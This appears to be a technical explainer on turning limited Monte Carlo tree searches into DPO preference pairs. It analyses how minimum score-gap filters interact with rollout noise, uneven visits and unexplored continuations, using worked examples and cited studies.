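# Minimum score gaps for preference pairs built from limited tree search

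## How a search tree becomes a set of training pairs

Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one labelled better than the other, to raise the probability that a language model produces the better output relative to the worse one. People can supply the labels, but for tasks with many steps, such as solving a mathematics problem or buying something on a website, developers often take them from a search. The model tries several continuations from the same point, a program scores the end of each attempt, and each step's quality is estimated by averaging the scores of the attempts that pass through it. Two steps from the same point then form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring step labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A search with a limited budget tries each step only a few times, so two steps with close scores may be equally good, or one may be much better in ways the search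 has not yet found, in which case the label can easily be wrong. Many pipelines therefore keep a pair only if its two scores differ by some minimum amount. This rule is imprecise because neither a small nor a large score difference proves whether the steps differ in quality.

### The search loop

A search tree is a branching record of the continuations a model has tried from one starting problem. Developers usually build it with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node is a step, which may be a line of reasoning or an agent's action, such as a click on a web page. Steps with the same preceding context are siblings. The model that generates the steps is the policy, and it is usually the one the developers want to train.

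The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) divides each pass of the search into four phases: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. The passes repeat until the search budget, the total number of attempts allowed for one problem, runs out.

Selection starts at the root of the tree and moves down, picking one child at each node. The classic rule for the pick is UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"):

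$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the context and $a$ is a candidate next step. $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the attempts that went through $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those attempts, and $N(s)$ is the number of attempts that reached $s$. The first term favours steps that have scored well. The second adds a bonus for rarely tried steps, which shrinks as a step gets more visits. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Świechowski and colleagues give $\sqrt{2}$ as the usual first value to test when scores lie between 0 and 1. The search tries each step once before applying the formula.

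*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) applied this rule at every node of a tree. The rule came from the study of slot machines, where a gambler has to learn which machine pays best while playing. Kocsis and Szepesvári reasoned that a search needs precise estimates for the options that look best, but must also keep returning to the poor-looking ones in case an early estimate was wrong. They proved that the chance of picking a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of attempts grows. That guarantee concerns long searches, while a pipeline that builds training pairs may stop after a few dozen attempts. The rule also aims to find the best option rather than measure them all equally well, so siblings end up with unequal visit counts.

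Pipelines for language models often use PUCT, a rule related to UCB1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) adopts a version in which the bonus is $c\,p(a\mid s)\sqrt{N(s)}/(1+N(s,a))$, where $p(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for the step, adjusted for length. Steps that the policy already favours therefore get more of the search budget.

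When selection reaches a leaf of the recorded tree, the search expands it. In a board game, the rules fix the list of possible moves, but a language model's next step could be almost any text. The policy therefore samples a few candidates, which are added to the tree as siblings. If the policy doesn't sample a better step, that step is missing from the tree.

The policy continues from a new step until it reaches an end state, such as a final answer or a completed booking. This continuation is called a rollout. A program then scores the result, most simply as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

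Backpropagation carries the score back up the path. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, write the update for every step on the path as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{Q(s,a)\,N(s,a) + R}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a)+1,$$

where $R$ is the score of the latest rollout. This is a running average: it gives the same number as adding up all the scores and dividing by how many there are. $Q(s,a)$ is the step's value estimate and $N(s,a)$ its visit count.

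With scores of 1 and 0, the value estimate is a success rate. Many systems mix in other signals. Xie and colleagues add the model's confidence that a step is correct. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with image description and combines the model's probability that a sentence mentions only things in the picture with a quality score for the finished description. So a difference of 0.1 between two estimates can mean different things in different systems.

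### Ten rollouts, worked through

In this invented example, one context has three candidate next steps, A, B and C. The budget is ten rollouts, each ending in success (1) or failure (0). The constant is $\sqrt{2}$, and ties go to the step listed first. A real search would also grow the tree beneath each step, but the table shows only the three siblings.

| Rollout | UCB1 score of A | UCB1 score of B | UCB1 score of C | Step tried | Result | New estimate for that step |
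|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | A | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | – | – | – | B | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | – | – | – | C | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 1.48 | A | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 2.67 | 1.67 | B | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 1.79 | B | 0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.84 | 1.76 | 1.89 | C | 0 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 1.81 | 1.39 | A | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.44 | A | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.48 | B | 0 | 0.50 |

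The seventh rollout goes to C even though its estimate is zero, because C has had only one visit, so its bonus is still large. That rollout also fails, and the search does not visit C again. The ninth rollout succeeds and raises A's running average from 2/3 after three visits to $(2/3 \times 3 + 1)/4 = 0.75$.

At the end, A has an estimate of 0.75 from four visits, B has 0.50 from four, and C has 0.00 from two. A leads B only because the last rollout failed. If it had succeeded, B's estimate would also be 0.75.

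### From estimates to pairs

Three siblings can form three pairs. A pair's gap is the difference between its two value estimates, so A over B has a gap of 0.25, B over C has 0.50, and A over C has 0.75.

Pipelines differ in how many of these pairs they use. Xie and colleagues take one pair at each depth of the tree, preferring the sibling with the highest value to the one with the lowest. In this example, that would leave only A over C. Chen and colleagues follow the best path and pair each step on it with its worst sibling. *MASPRM* (2025) uses the pairs to train a verifier, a model that scores steps, for systems of several cooperating agents. It defines its training set as every ordered pair of siblings, but in practice draws at most eight pairs from each tree of 40 rollouts. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring siblings favours wide gaps without setting a minimum, but the gap is still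 small in a context where all the siblings score nearly alike.

A pipeline can also pair whole trajectories, or complete attempts. The five successes and five failures among the ten rollouts above would allow up to 25 such pairs. Chen and colleagues use sibling pairs and also match the complete path that has the highest cumulative value with the one that has the lowest. A failed attempt may contain a dozen sound steps before the mistake, and training on a trajectory pair lowers the probability of all of them. Siblings share all earlier steps, so their label applies only to the step where they differ. But that label is estimated by averaging a few rollouts, whereas a complete attempt at a mathematics problem can be labeled by whether it reached the right answer.

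### What the training loss uses

Most of these pipelines train the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. It builds on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which gives each option $y$ in context $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that option 1 beats option 2 at

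$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

The older recipe fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best policy under that penalty has a known form, $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this makes $r(x,y)$ the sum of two parts: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta\log Z(x)$. The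 awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both options in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy. For a single pair it is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

and training minimises the average of this quantity over the whole set of preference pairs. The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares the probabilities that two policies, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, give to the same option. The context is $x$: for sibling pairs, the problem plus every step so far. The chosen option is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ ("w" for win, "l" for lose). $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, normally a copy from before training began. The positive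 number $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that copy.

The value estimates determine which option is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but they do not appear in the loss. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r(x,y)$ is $\beta\log\rho(y)$, the reward implicit in the policy itself. At the start of training the policy and its reference copy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. A over B, with its gap of 0.25, therefore counts as much as A over C, with its gap of 0.75. Later the weight falls for pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled and rises for pairs that it ranks the other way. This is sensible if the labels are right, but if a pair carries an order error, meaning a label that reverses the true order of quality, its weight increases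 the more the policy disagrees with the label.

Some variants of the DPO loss include the score gap. *ELMER* (2026) pairs options that share a parent and replaces the argument of $\sigma$ with $\beta\,\Delta r_\theta - \lambda m$, where $\beta\,\Delta r_\theta$ is the bracketed difference in the DPO loss, $m$ is the gap rescaled to at most 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The wider a pair's gap, the further the policy must separate its two options to reach a given loss. Standard DPO has no such term, so a pipeline that uses it has to account for the gap when it chooses which pairs to train on.

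### The margin filter

The rule for that decision is the margin filter. With a threshold $\tau$, it keeps the pair $(a_w, a_l)$ if

$$|\,Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a_l)\,| \ge \tau$$

and discards it otherwise. A discarded pair is a close pair. In the invented tree, $\tau = 0.3$ keeps A over C and B over C and drops A over B. The formula takes no account of visit counts: B over C passes, although C's estimate rests on only two rollouts and one success in two would have equalled B's 0.50.

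One argument for such a filter does not depend on searches being short. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) study Direct Nash Optimization, a training method whose full form uses soft labels. The full loss gives the chosen option a target probability of $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, and gives the rejected option the rest. As $\sigma(\Delta)$ approaches one, the rejected option's share approaches zero and the loss approaches the DPO loss. The practical version therefore keeps only pairs with a large margin, so that treating each label as certain does little harm. Its scores are ratings from a language model with a rubric, not search values, but the same algebra applies to both.

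Applying the argument to a search tree raises two problems. First, success rates differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is only 0.73, so the target approaches 1 only if the rewards are rescaled, a condition that Tsai and colleagues state. Second, and more seriously, the argument concerns the true difference between two options, but the filter uses only an estimate, which can be far from the true difference after four visits to each step.

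### Where the practice came from

Monte Carlo tree search developed in programs that play Go. Rémi Coulom published a version in 2006, as did Kocsis and Szepesvári. According to Świechowski and colleagues, it raised Go programs from 14 kyu, an average amateur level, to 5 dan, which is advanced but below professional level. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined the search with deep neural networks in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the search to generate training data. The search finds better moves than the network would pick alone, the network learns from them, and the improved network guides the next search.

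In 2024 several groups applied that loop to language models, with DPO as the learning step. Xie and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, and raised its accuracy by 5.9 percentage points to 81.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 5.8 points to 34.7% on the competition problems of MATH. They described labels from search values as noisy. Putta and colleagues applied the method to agents on live websites and included an explicit threshold.

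By 2025, tree search was an established way to build preference pairs for DPO. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that it is rare in online reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rollouts as it produces them, because tree search runs rollouts one after another and so uses parallel hardware inefficiently. Their method starts many branches at once and compares sibling branches within the reinforcement learning update. They show that when outcomes are scored 1 or 0, the method's gradient has the same form as that of step-level DPO and differs only in the weight given to each comparison.

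Chen and colleagues trained models that describe images on sibling pairs with a minimum score gap of 0.05, using 120,000 pairs in each of three rounds. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of descriptions that mention an absent object fell from 49.0% to 27.6%. In one-round tests, adding search to the sentence-level check lowered this share only from 46.7% to 45.6%. Including the score for the finished description in each step's value lowered it further, to 32.0%. None of the tests varied the threshold, so how much the filter contributed is unclear.

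## How much of a score is chance after a short search

Whether a minimum gap of 0.05 or 0.3 removes the right pairs depends partly on how much scores vary by chance. In the invented tree of ten rollouts, A's lead over B depended entirely on the last result. This variation is easy to calculate if every rollout either succeeds or fails and no rollout affects another. In real searches, rollouts often do affect one another, which usually makes the error larger.

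### The standard error of a score and of a gap

Let $p$ be a step's true success rate, meaning the share of rollouts that would succeed if the policy ran an unlimited number of them from that step. One rollout scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from $p$, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance of a sum of independent results is the sum of their variances, so $n$ rollouts give $np(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get an average divides the variance by $n^2$. The value estimate therefore has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is the square root of that. When two siblings have independent errors, the variances add even though the estimates subtract, so the standard error of their gap is

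$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

| Rollouts per step | Distance between possible scores | Standard error of a score, true rate 0.5 | Standard error of a score, true rate 0.9 | Standard error of a gap, both rates 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.212 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.250 |
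| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.177 |
| 32 | 0.03125 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.125 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, derive the same variance for the step labels that train verifiers. They also prove that no unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) from only those $n$ results has a smaller variance. To do better, a pipeline needs more rollouts or other information.

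The formula needs the true success rates, which are unknown, so people usually substitute the estimated rates. This fails badly when an estimate is near 0 or 1. Step C in the invented tree failed both of its rollouts, so putting $p = 0$ into the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a step with a true success rate of 0.5 would fail both rollouts a quarter of the time.

*Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) gives a more cautious bound that holds for any true rate. The average of $m$ independent scores between 0 and 1 lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2m)}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\eta$. For eight rollouts and 95% confidence, that distance is 0.48. The bound is loose, but under it an estimate of 0.5 from eight rollouts is compatible with any true rate from 0.02 to 0.98.

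Gaps and standard errors also depend on the scoring scale. *MASPRM* scores a failure as −1 instead of 0, which doubles both. A score that allows partial credit between 0 and 1 usually has a smaller variance than a pass/fail score with the same average, and never a larger one.

### Two steps with eight rollouts each

Suppose step X has a true success rate of 0.6 and step Y has 0.5, and the search runs eight rollouts from each. The standard error of the measured gap is $\sqrt{0.24/8 + 0.25/8} = 0.247$, about two and a half times the true gap of 0.1.

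The exact chances follow from the binomial distribution. X gets $k$ successes with probability $\binom{8}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{8-k}$, and Y with probability $\binom{8}{k}\,0.5^8$. The search orders the two correctly when X gets more successes than Y. Each row below multiplies X's chance of exactly $k$ successes by Y's chance of fewer than $k$ for a correct ordering, and by Y's chance of exactly $k$ for a tie.

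| Successes | Score | Chance for X | Chance for Y | Chance that Y has fewer | X has this many and Y fewer | Both have this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 4.1% | 10.9% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 12.4% | 21.9% | 14.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
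| 5 | 0.625 | 27.9% | 21.9% | 63.7% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 0.750 | 20.9% | 10.9% | 85.5% | 17.9% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 0.875 | 9.0% | 3.1% | 96.5% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Total (before rounding) | | 100% | 100% | | 56.3% | 18.2% |

The search ranks the two steps correctly 56.3% of the time, ties them 18.2% of the time and reverses them 25.5% of the time. A pipeline that skips ties but sets no minimum gap would therefore mislabel 31% of the pairs it kept from steps like these. *MASPRM* also skips ties and sets no minimum gap, but it draws its pairs only from the highest- and lowest-valued siblings.

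With eight rollouts per step, scores are multiples of 0.125, so the measured gap is either zero or at least 0.125 and can never equal the true gap of 0.1. Any threshold up to 0.125 would remove only the ties. Smaller gaps appear only when visit counts differ. For example, five successes in eight rollouts and three in five give a gap of 0.025, which comes more from the different denominators than from any difference between the steps.

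### The cost of uneven visits

Sibling steps in a search tree rarely get equal numbers of visits, which makes the gap between their scores less reliable. If two steps have success rates near 0.5 and get 7 rollouts each, the standard error of the gap is about 0.27. If one step gets 12 rollouts and the other gets 2, the standard error rises to about 0.38, roughly the same as with three or four rollouts each. More visits to the favoured step barely help, because the other step's two rollouts alone contribute 0.35.

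In the example of X and Y, splitting fourteen rollouts evenly ranks them in the wrong order 26% of the time. Giving X twelve rollouts and Y two raises that to 33%, largely because Y has a 25% chance of succeeding on both and getting a perfect score.

This calculation fixes the visit counts in advance, which a real search does not do. UCB1 would soon return to a step that began with two successes and would tend to leave one that began with two failures. The steps with few visits in a finished tree are therefore disproportionately those whose early results were unlucky, and the standard error does not include the bias from this selection.

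### How many rollouts real searches run

Backgammon researchers used far more simulations in the 1990s. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), a paper from that decade that went online much later, says that picking the best move requires 10,000 or more simulated games per candidate. For a pass/fail score near 0.5, 10,000 trials would give a standard error of 0.005. The backgammon program could run that many games because each simulated move took little computation.

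Rollouts played by a language model are slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters takes 3 to 6 seconds to reason and act at each step. Scoring one candidate with eight rollouts of ten steps each would therefore take four to eight minutes if the rollouts ran one after another. *ProAct* uses random moves instead, so it can run enough rollouts to get a stable average. But that average measures how well a random player would do from that point, and it may rank the options differently than the model's own rollouts would.

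Most pipelines keep the language model and run only a few search iterations. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, built preference pairs for online shopping and question answering from at most 30 iterations per task, sampling five actions at each expansion. Spread evenly, 30 iterations give six rollouts to each of the first five siblings and about one to each of their 25 children. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on iterations may make the values inaccurate, but argue that telling a winning action from a losing one is easier than estimating its value. That is true of actions that differ greatly, and they favour such pairs by using the lowest-valued candidate as the rejected action, but the argument helps little with steps as close as X and Y.

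The search also stops as soon as any rollout receives the full reward of 1. Rewards in the question-answering task are either 0 or 1, so a tree can contain at most one success, and the ranking of two siblings may depend on which one happened to lead to it.

Zhai and colleagues trained a model on these pairs and checked how often it agreed with the search's labels on unseen tasks. Agreement was 83% for shopping, which gives partial credit, and 67% for question answering. They attribute the difference to the pass/fail reward and the early stopping. Errors in the test labels also lower agreement, so neither figure measures how many labels were right. Even a judge who knew the true success rates of X and Y would agree with only 69% of the untied labels.

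*MASPRM* uses a somewhat larger budget of 40 rollouts per tree, but each node can have up to three children, so the number of visits per node falls quickly with depth. If the rollouts are spread evenly, each first step gets about 13 visits, each second step four or five, and each third step one or two. In the paper's four-turn system for grade-school mathematics, the fourth turn produces the answer, so that turn's score involves no further chance. The third turn therefore has the weakest estimates.

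Some recent agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia text use still fewer rollouts. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents by reinforcement learning on trees with 22 leaves per question. Each tree starts with ten complete attempts, and two later rounds add six branches each. A new branch starts with one rollout. If its sibling also has only one, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 0.7 at success rates near 0.5.

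Pipelines that label steps for verifiers often skip tree search and sample rollouts directly from each step, so every step gets a guaranteed number of rollouts. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight per step. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, say earlier work normally used a fixed 16.

A very short search may not complete any rollouts, which leaves no outcomes to average. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran a form of Monte Carlo tree search with two small Llama models on 500 competition problems. With a cap of 3,000 generated tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, the search reached a final answer, right or wrong, on only 26% to 29% of the problems, compared with 69% to 71% at 10,000 tokens. Mahila and colleagues attribute the failures to value estimates that stay noisy until enough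 rollouts finish, a problem that worsens in deeper trees. However, they measured how often the search reached an answer, not the noise itself.

### What happens as rollouts are added

Ma and colleagues replaced the fixed 16 with a rule that starts with six rollouts per step and continues, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. Steps with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, while steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. These averages closely match the formula, which gives a standard error of 0.11 both for 20 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 and for seven at 0.1. The rule therefore gives roughly equal precision at every step, whereas a fixed count uses too many rollouts at the extremes and too few in the middle. The rule's weakness is that its measure of uncertainty comes from the same noisy results. A step with a true rate of 0.3 fails all six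 of its first rollouts 12% of the time, and its estimate may then appear certain.

Many real steps can be scored more precisely than the worst case, a success rate of 0.5, where the average of four pass/fail samples has a standard error of 0.25. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model finish its reasoning on mathematics problems and then write the answer four times. The variance of the scores averaged 38.5% of the pass/fail maximum, which implies a standard error of about 0.16 for an average of four. These scores had less room to vary than scores sampled after an early step, because the reasoning was already complete when sampling began.

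Wang and colleagues also compared two ways to use a sampling budget. Under their approximations, sampling more lines of reasoning can't reduce the error in each one's relative score below a certain level, while sampling more continuations of each line reduces that error towards zero. In their experiments, four lines of reasoning with four answers each matched or slightly beat sixteen lines with one answer each, and used much less computing. The same choice arises in a search that builds preference pairs, where extra siblings provide more pairs to choose from but don't make any one score more reliable.

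The rule that turns successes into labels can matter as much as the number of rollouts. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* examines a rule that marks a step as good if any of its rollouts succeeds. For a step with a true success rate of 0.1, eight rollouts produce that label 57% of the time and sixteen produce it 81% of the time. The average over rollouts would instead settle around 0.1. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that labels based on one or two successes harm training, because such successes are often incidental, as when the model later corrects its own mistake. These steps act like bad steps mislabeled as good. The evidence for a preference pair is equally weak if the chosen step succeeded once in eight rollouts and its sibling never did.

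Sun and colleagues lowered the variance without new rollouts. A step's true value equals the average value of the steps that may follow it, so they blend its estimate with that of the next step, which the pipeline has already sampled. In their simulation, eight rollouts per step then give about the precision of ten. Training a verifier on the blended labels also raised its accuracy by 2.2 percentage points when choosing among 32 candidate solutions to MATH problems. Random error in the labels therefore reduces accuracy measurably, even when training averages over many labels.

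### Rollouts that share later steps

The standard-error formula is exact when the policy starts every rollout afresh from the step. *Reason in Chains, Learn in Trees* (2026) shows that the covariance between rollouts is then zero and the variance is inversely proportional to their number. The context before the step causes no problem because both siblings share it. Problems arise further down the tree, because a search keeps a few children under each step and reuses them in later rollouts. The rollouts that count towards one step therefore often share the next step too.

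Suppose a step succeeds half the time because half of the policy's possible next steps have a success rate of 0.8 and half have 0.2. The search samples two next steps and runs four rollouts through each. Luck in the rollouts contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 / 8 = 0.02$ to the variance of the step's estimate. Luck in which next steps the policy sampled contributes $0.09/2 = 0.045$, where 0.09 is the variance of a rate that is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.065} = 0.25$, compared with 0.18 for eight rollouts that each sample their own next step. The search's eight rollouts are therefore about as precise as four of those. More rollouts through the same two next steps can't bring the error below 0.21, because a quarter of the time both have a success rate of 0.2 and the estimate settles near 0.2 instead of 0.5.

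Fu and colleagues give the general formula. If $N$ leaves fall into groups of sizes $m_c$ that share an ancestor, each leaf's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and two scores in the same group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + \rho\left(\frac{\sum_c m_c^2}{N} - 1\right)\right].$$

With no correlation, the bracket equals 1 and the simple formula returns. In the example above, $\rho$ is 0.36 and the bracket is 2.08.

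In 512 of their trees, Fu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.385 between leaves with a common ancestor at depth 1, rising to 0.594 at depth 4. They do not convert these figures into an effective number of rollouts because the formula requires fixed group sizes, and their search sets its branch points as it runs. Part of the correlation between leaves under the same first step reflects how good that step is compared with its siblings, which is what the search is meant to measure. Only the extra correlation from sharing later steps makes the first step's score less reliable.

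*The Critical Horizon* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.49 between rollouts on the same GSM8K problem and found that 16 of them reduced variance only as much as 2.2 independent ones. Such rollouts correlate across a problem set because easy problems produce mostly successes and hard ones mostly failures, so the figure does not mean that 16 fresh rollouts from one step are equivalent to only about two independent ones.

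Sharing steps between rollouts can reduce the error if the search makes the children under a step differ. In the example, the variance would have been 0.02 if the search had guaranteed one good and one poor next step, compared with 0.031 for eight independent rollouts. Ordinary sampling doesn't guarantee this, so the simple formula usually underestimates the error for a tree.

Researchers disagree about how much of the error in step labels is due to chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from variance, while *SCAN* (2025) attributes it mainly to the model that completes the rollouts, which can make a mistake after a correct step. They judge the labels by different standards. Fresh rollouts give an unbiased estimate of how often this particular model succeeds from a step, and running more of them makes the estimate more precise. But if the label is meant to show whether the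 step itself is correct, more rollouts may not fix it, because a weak model can keep failing after a correct step.

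## Errors from where the search has not looked

Fresh rollouts from a step all estimate the policy's success rate from that step, but what a search average estimates changes as the tree grows. Selection sends more visits to the continuations that have scored well, which changes the mix of continuations being averaged. Kocsis and Szepesvári describe these payoffs as drifting in time. A step's score can therefore change a great deal between its sixth visit and its sixtieth, even without noise in the rollouts.

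### A good continuation found late

In this invented example, D and E are siblings, and most next steps after either one succeed a third of the time. But one in ten of the policy's samples after D is a better next step that succeeds 90% of the time, and E has no equivalent. The search starts with two next steps under each sibling and adds a third after the sixth rollout. Under D, the third happens to be the better one. The later visit counts are roughly what UCB1 would produce with a constant of $\sqrt{2}$.

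| Step | True success rate | Successes after 6 visits | Successes after 60 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, next step 1 | 0.33 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 8 |
| D, next step 2 | 0.33 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 8 |
| D, next step 3 | 0.90 | not yet sampled | 40 of 44 |
| **D, search average** | | **2 of 6 (0.33)** | **45 of 60 (0.75)** |
| E, next step 1 | 0.33 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 20 |
| E, next step 2 | 0.33 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 20 |
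| E, next step 3 | 0.33 | not yet sampled | 6 of 20 |
| **E, search average** | | **2 of 6 (0.33)** | **20 of 60 (0.33)** |

The gap is zero after six visits each, so a margin filter would discard the pair, but the gap is 0.42 after 60 visits each. The early scores were accurate for the continuations the search had tried, and they were close only because the search was unfinished.

Fresh rollouts would have shown little of this difference, because the policy takes the good next step only a tenth of the time. Its success rate from D is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.33 = 0.39$, only 0.06 above its rate from E. D is much better than E for a policy that has learned to take the good next step, but barely better for the current one. A pipeline that trains on D over E should therefore also train on D's third next step over its siblings.

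*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weighted tree average matches the policy's expected result, here its success rate, if the search decides how many branches to sample at each point, and how much weight to give each, before seeing what follows. Weighting D's three next steps equally, instead of by visits, lowers its average from 0.75 to 0.51. Over many searches, most of which would miss the good step, these equal-weight averages would centre near 0.39.

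When Lu and colleagues estimated training gradients for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, adding 15 extra branches raised the relative bias from 0.13 to 0.49 without the weights, but it stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 with them. However, a search that uses results to decide where to expand breaks the condition, and some bias returns.

### Large gaps between equal steps

Now suppose that E has an equally rare good continuation, so the two steps are equally good. A search that samples three next steps under each sibling misses a given sibling's good one 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). It finds a good one under exactly one of the two siblings 40% of the time. In that case, the gap after 60 visits to each sibling is about 0.4, and running more rollouts through the same six next steps would not close it.

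Unfinished search can therefore hide a real difference or create a large false one. A margin filter discards the pair in the first case, even though D is better, and keeps it in the second, even though the steps are equal.

Uneven visits can also create false score gaps. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that when a sampling rule favours options with high averages, each option's average tends to fall below its true mean. If an option's early results are too low by chance, the rule samples it less, so its average often stays too low, whereas further sampling corrects an average that starts too high.

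For example, suppose a step has a true success rate of 0.5, and the search gives it two rollouts, abandons it if both fail, and otherwise gives it eight more. The step ends with a score of zero a quarter of the time. Otherwise its score averages 0.53, so the overall average is 0.40. A sibling of equal quality that always gets ten rollouts averages 0.50. The typical bias is modest, but the abandoned steps produce gaps of about 0.5, which would pass most thresholds.

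The bias can also be upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when results look good, or choosing an option because its average is high, pushes the reported average up, so the net bias can have either sign. Zhai and colleagues' searches stop in this way because they end at the first full reward. Choosing the best and worst of several siblings widens the measured gap further.

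A larger budget corrects these errors only if the search can still reach the untried continuations. Mahila and colleagues also tested a search that merges siblings with similar text, keeping one and permanently dropping the other's unexplored branches. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it reached an answer on 42% to 43% of problems whether the cap was 3,000 or 10,000 tokens. It usually stopped because it had nothing left to expand.

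### What the convergence results promise

Kocsis and Szepesvári state that the average at the root approaches the value of the best available action, with a bias that shrinks in proportion to $\log(n)/n$ after $n$ rollouts. In the example, D's search average would slowly approach 0.90, the success rate of its best next step, rather than the policy's own rate of 0.39. At 60 visits, the average is still well below 0.90 because it includes rollouts through weaker continuations.

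Their bounds say almost nothing about searches this short. For UCB1 with a constant of $\sqrt{2}$, one of their theorems limits the expected number of visits to an inferior option to

$$\frac{32\ln n}{\Delta^2} + 2N_0 + \frac{\pi^2}{3},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in true value between that option and the best one, and $N_0$ is 1 when every option has a fixed success rate. For D's next steps $\Delta$ is 0.57, so after 60 visits the theorem guarantees that each inferior option has received no more than about 413 of them. The limit falls below the total number of visits only after about 650.

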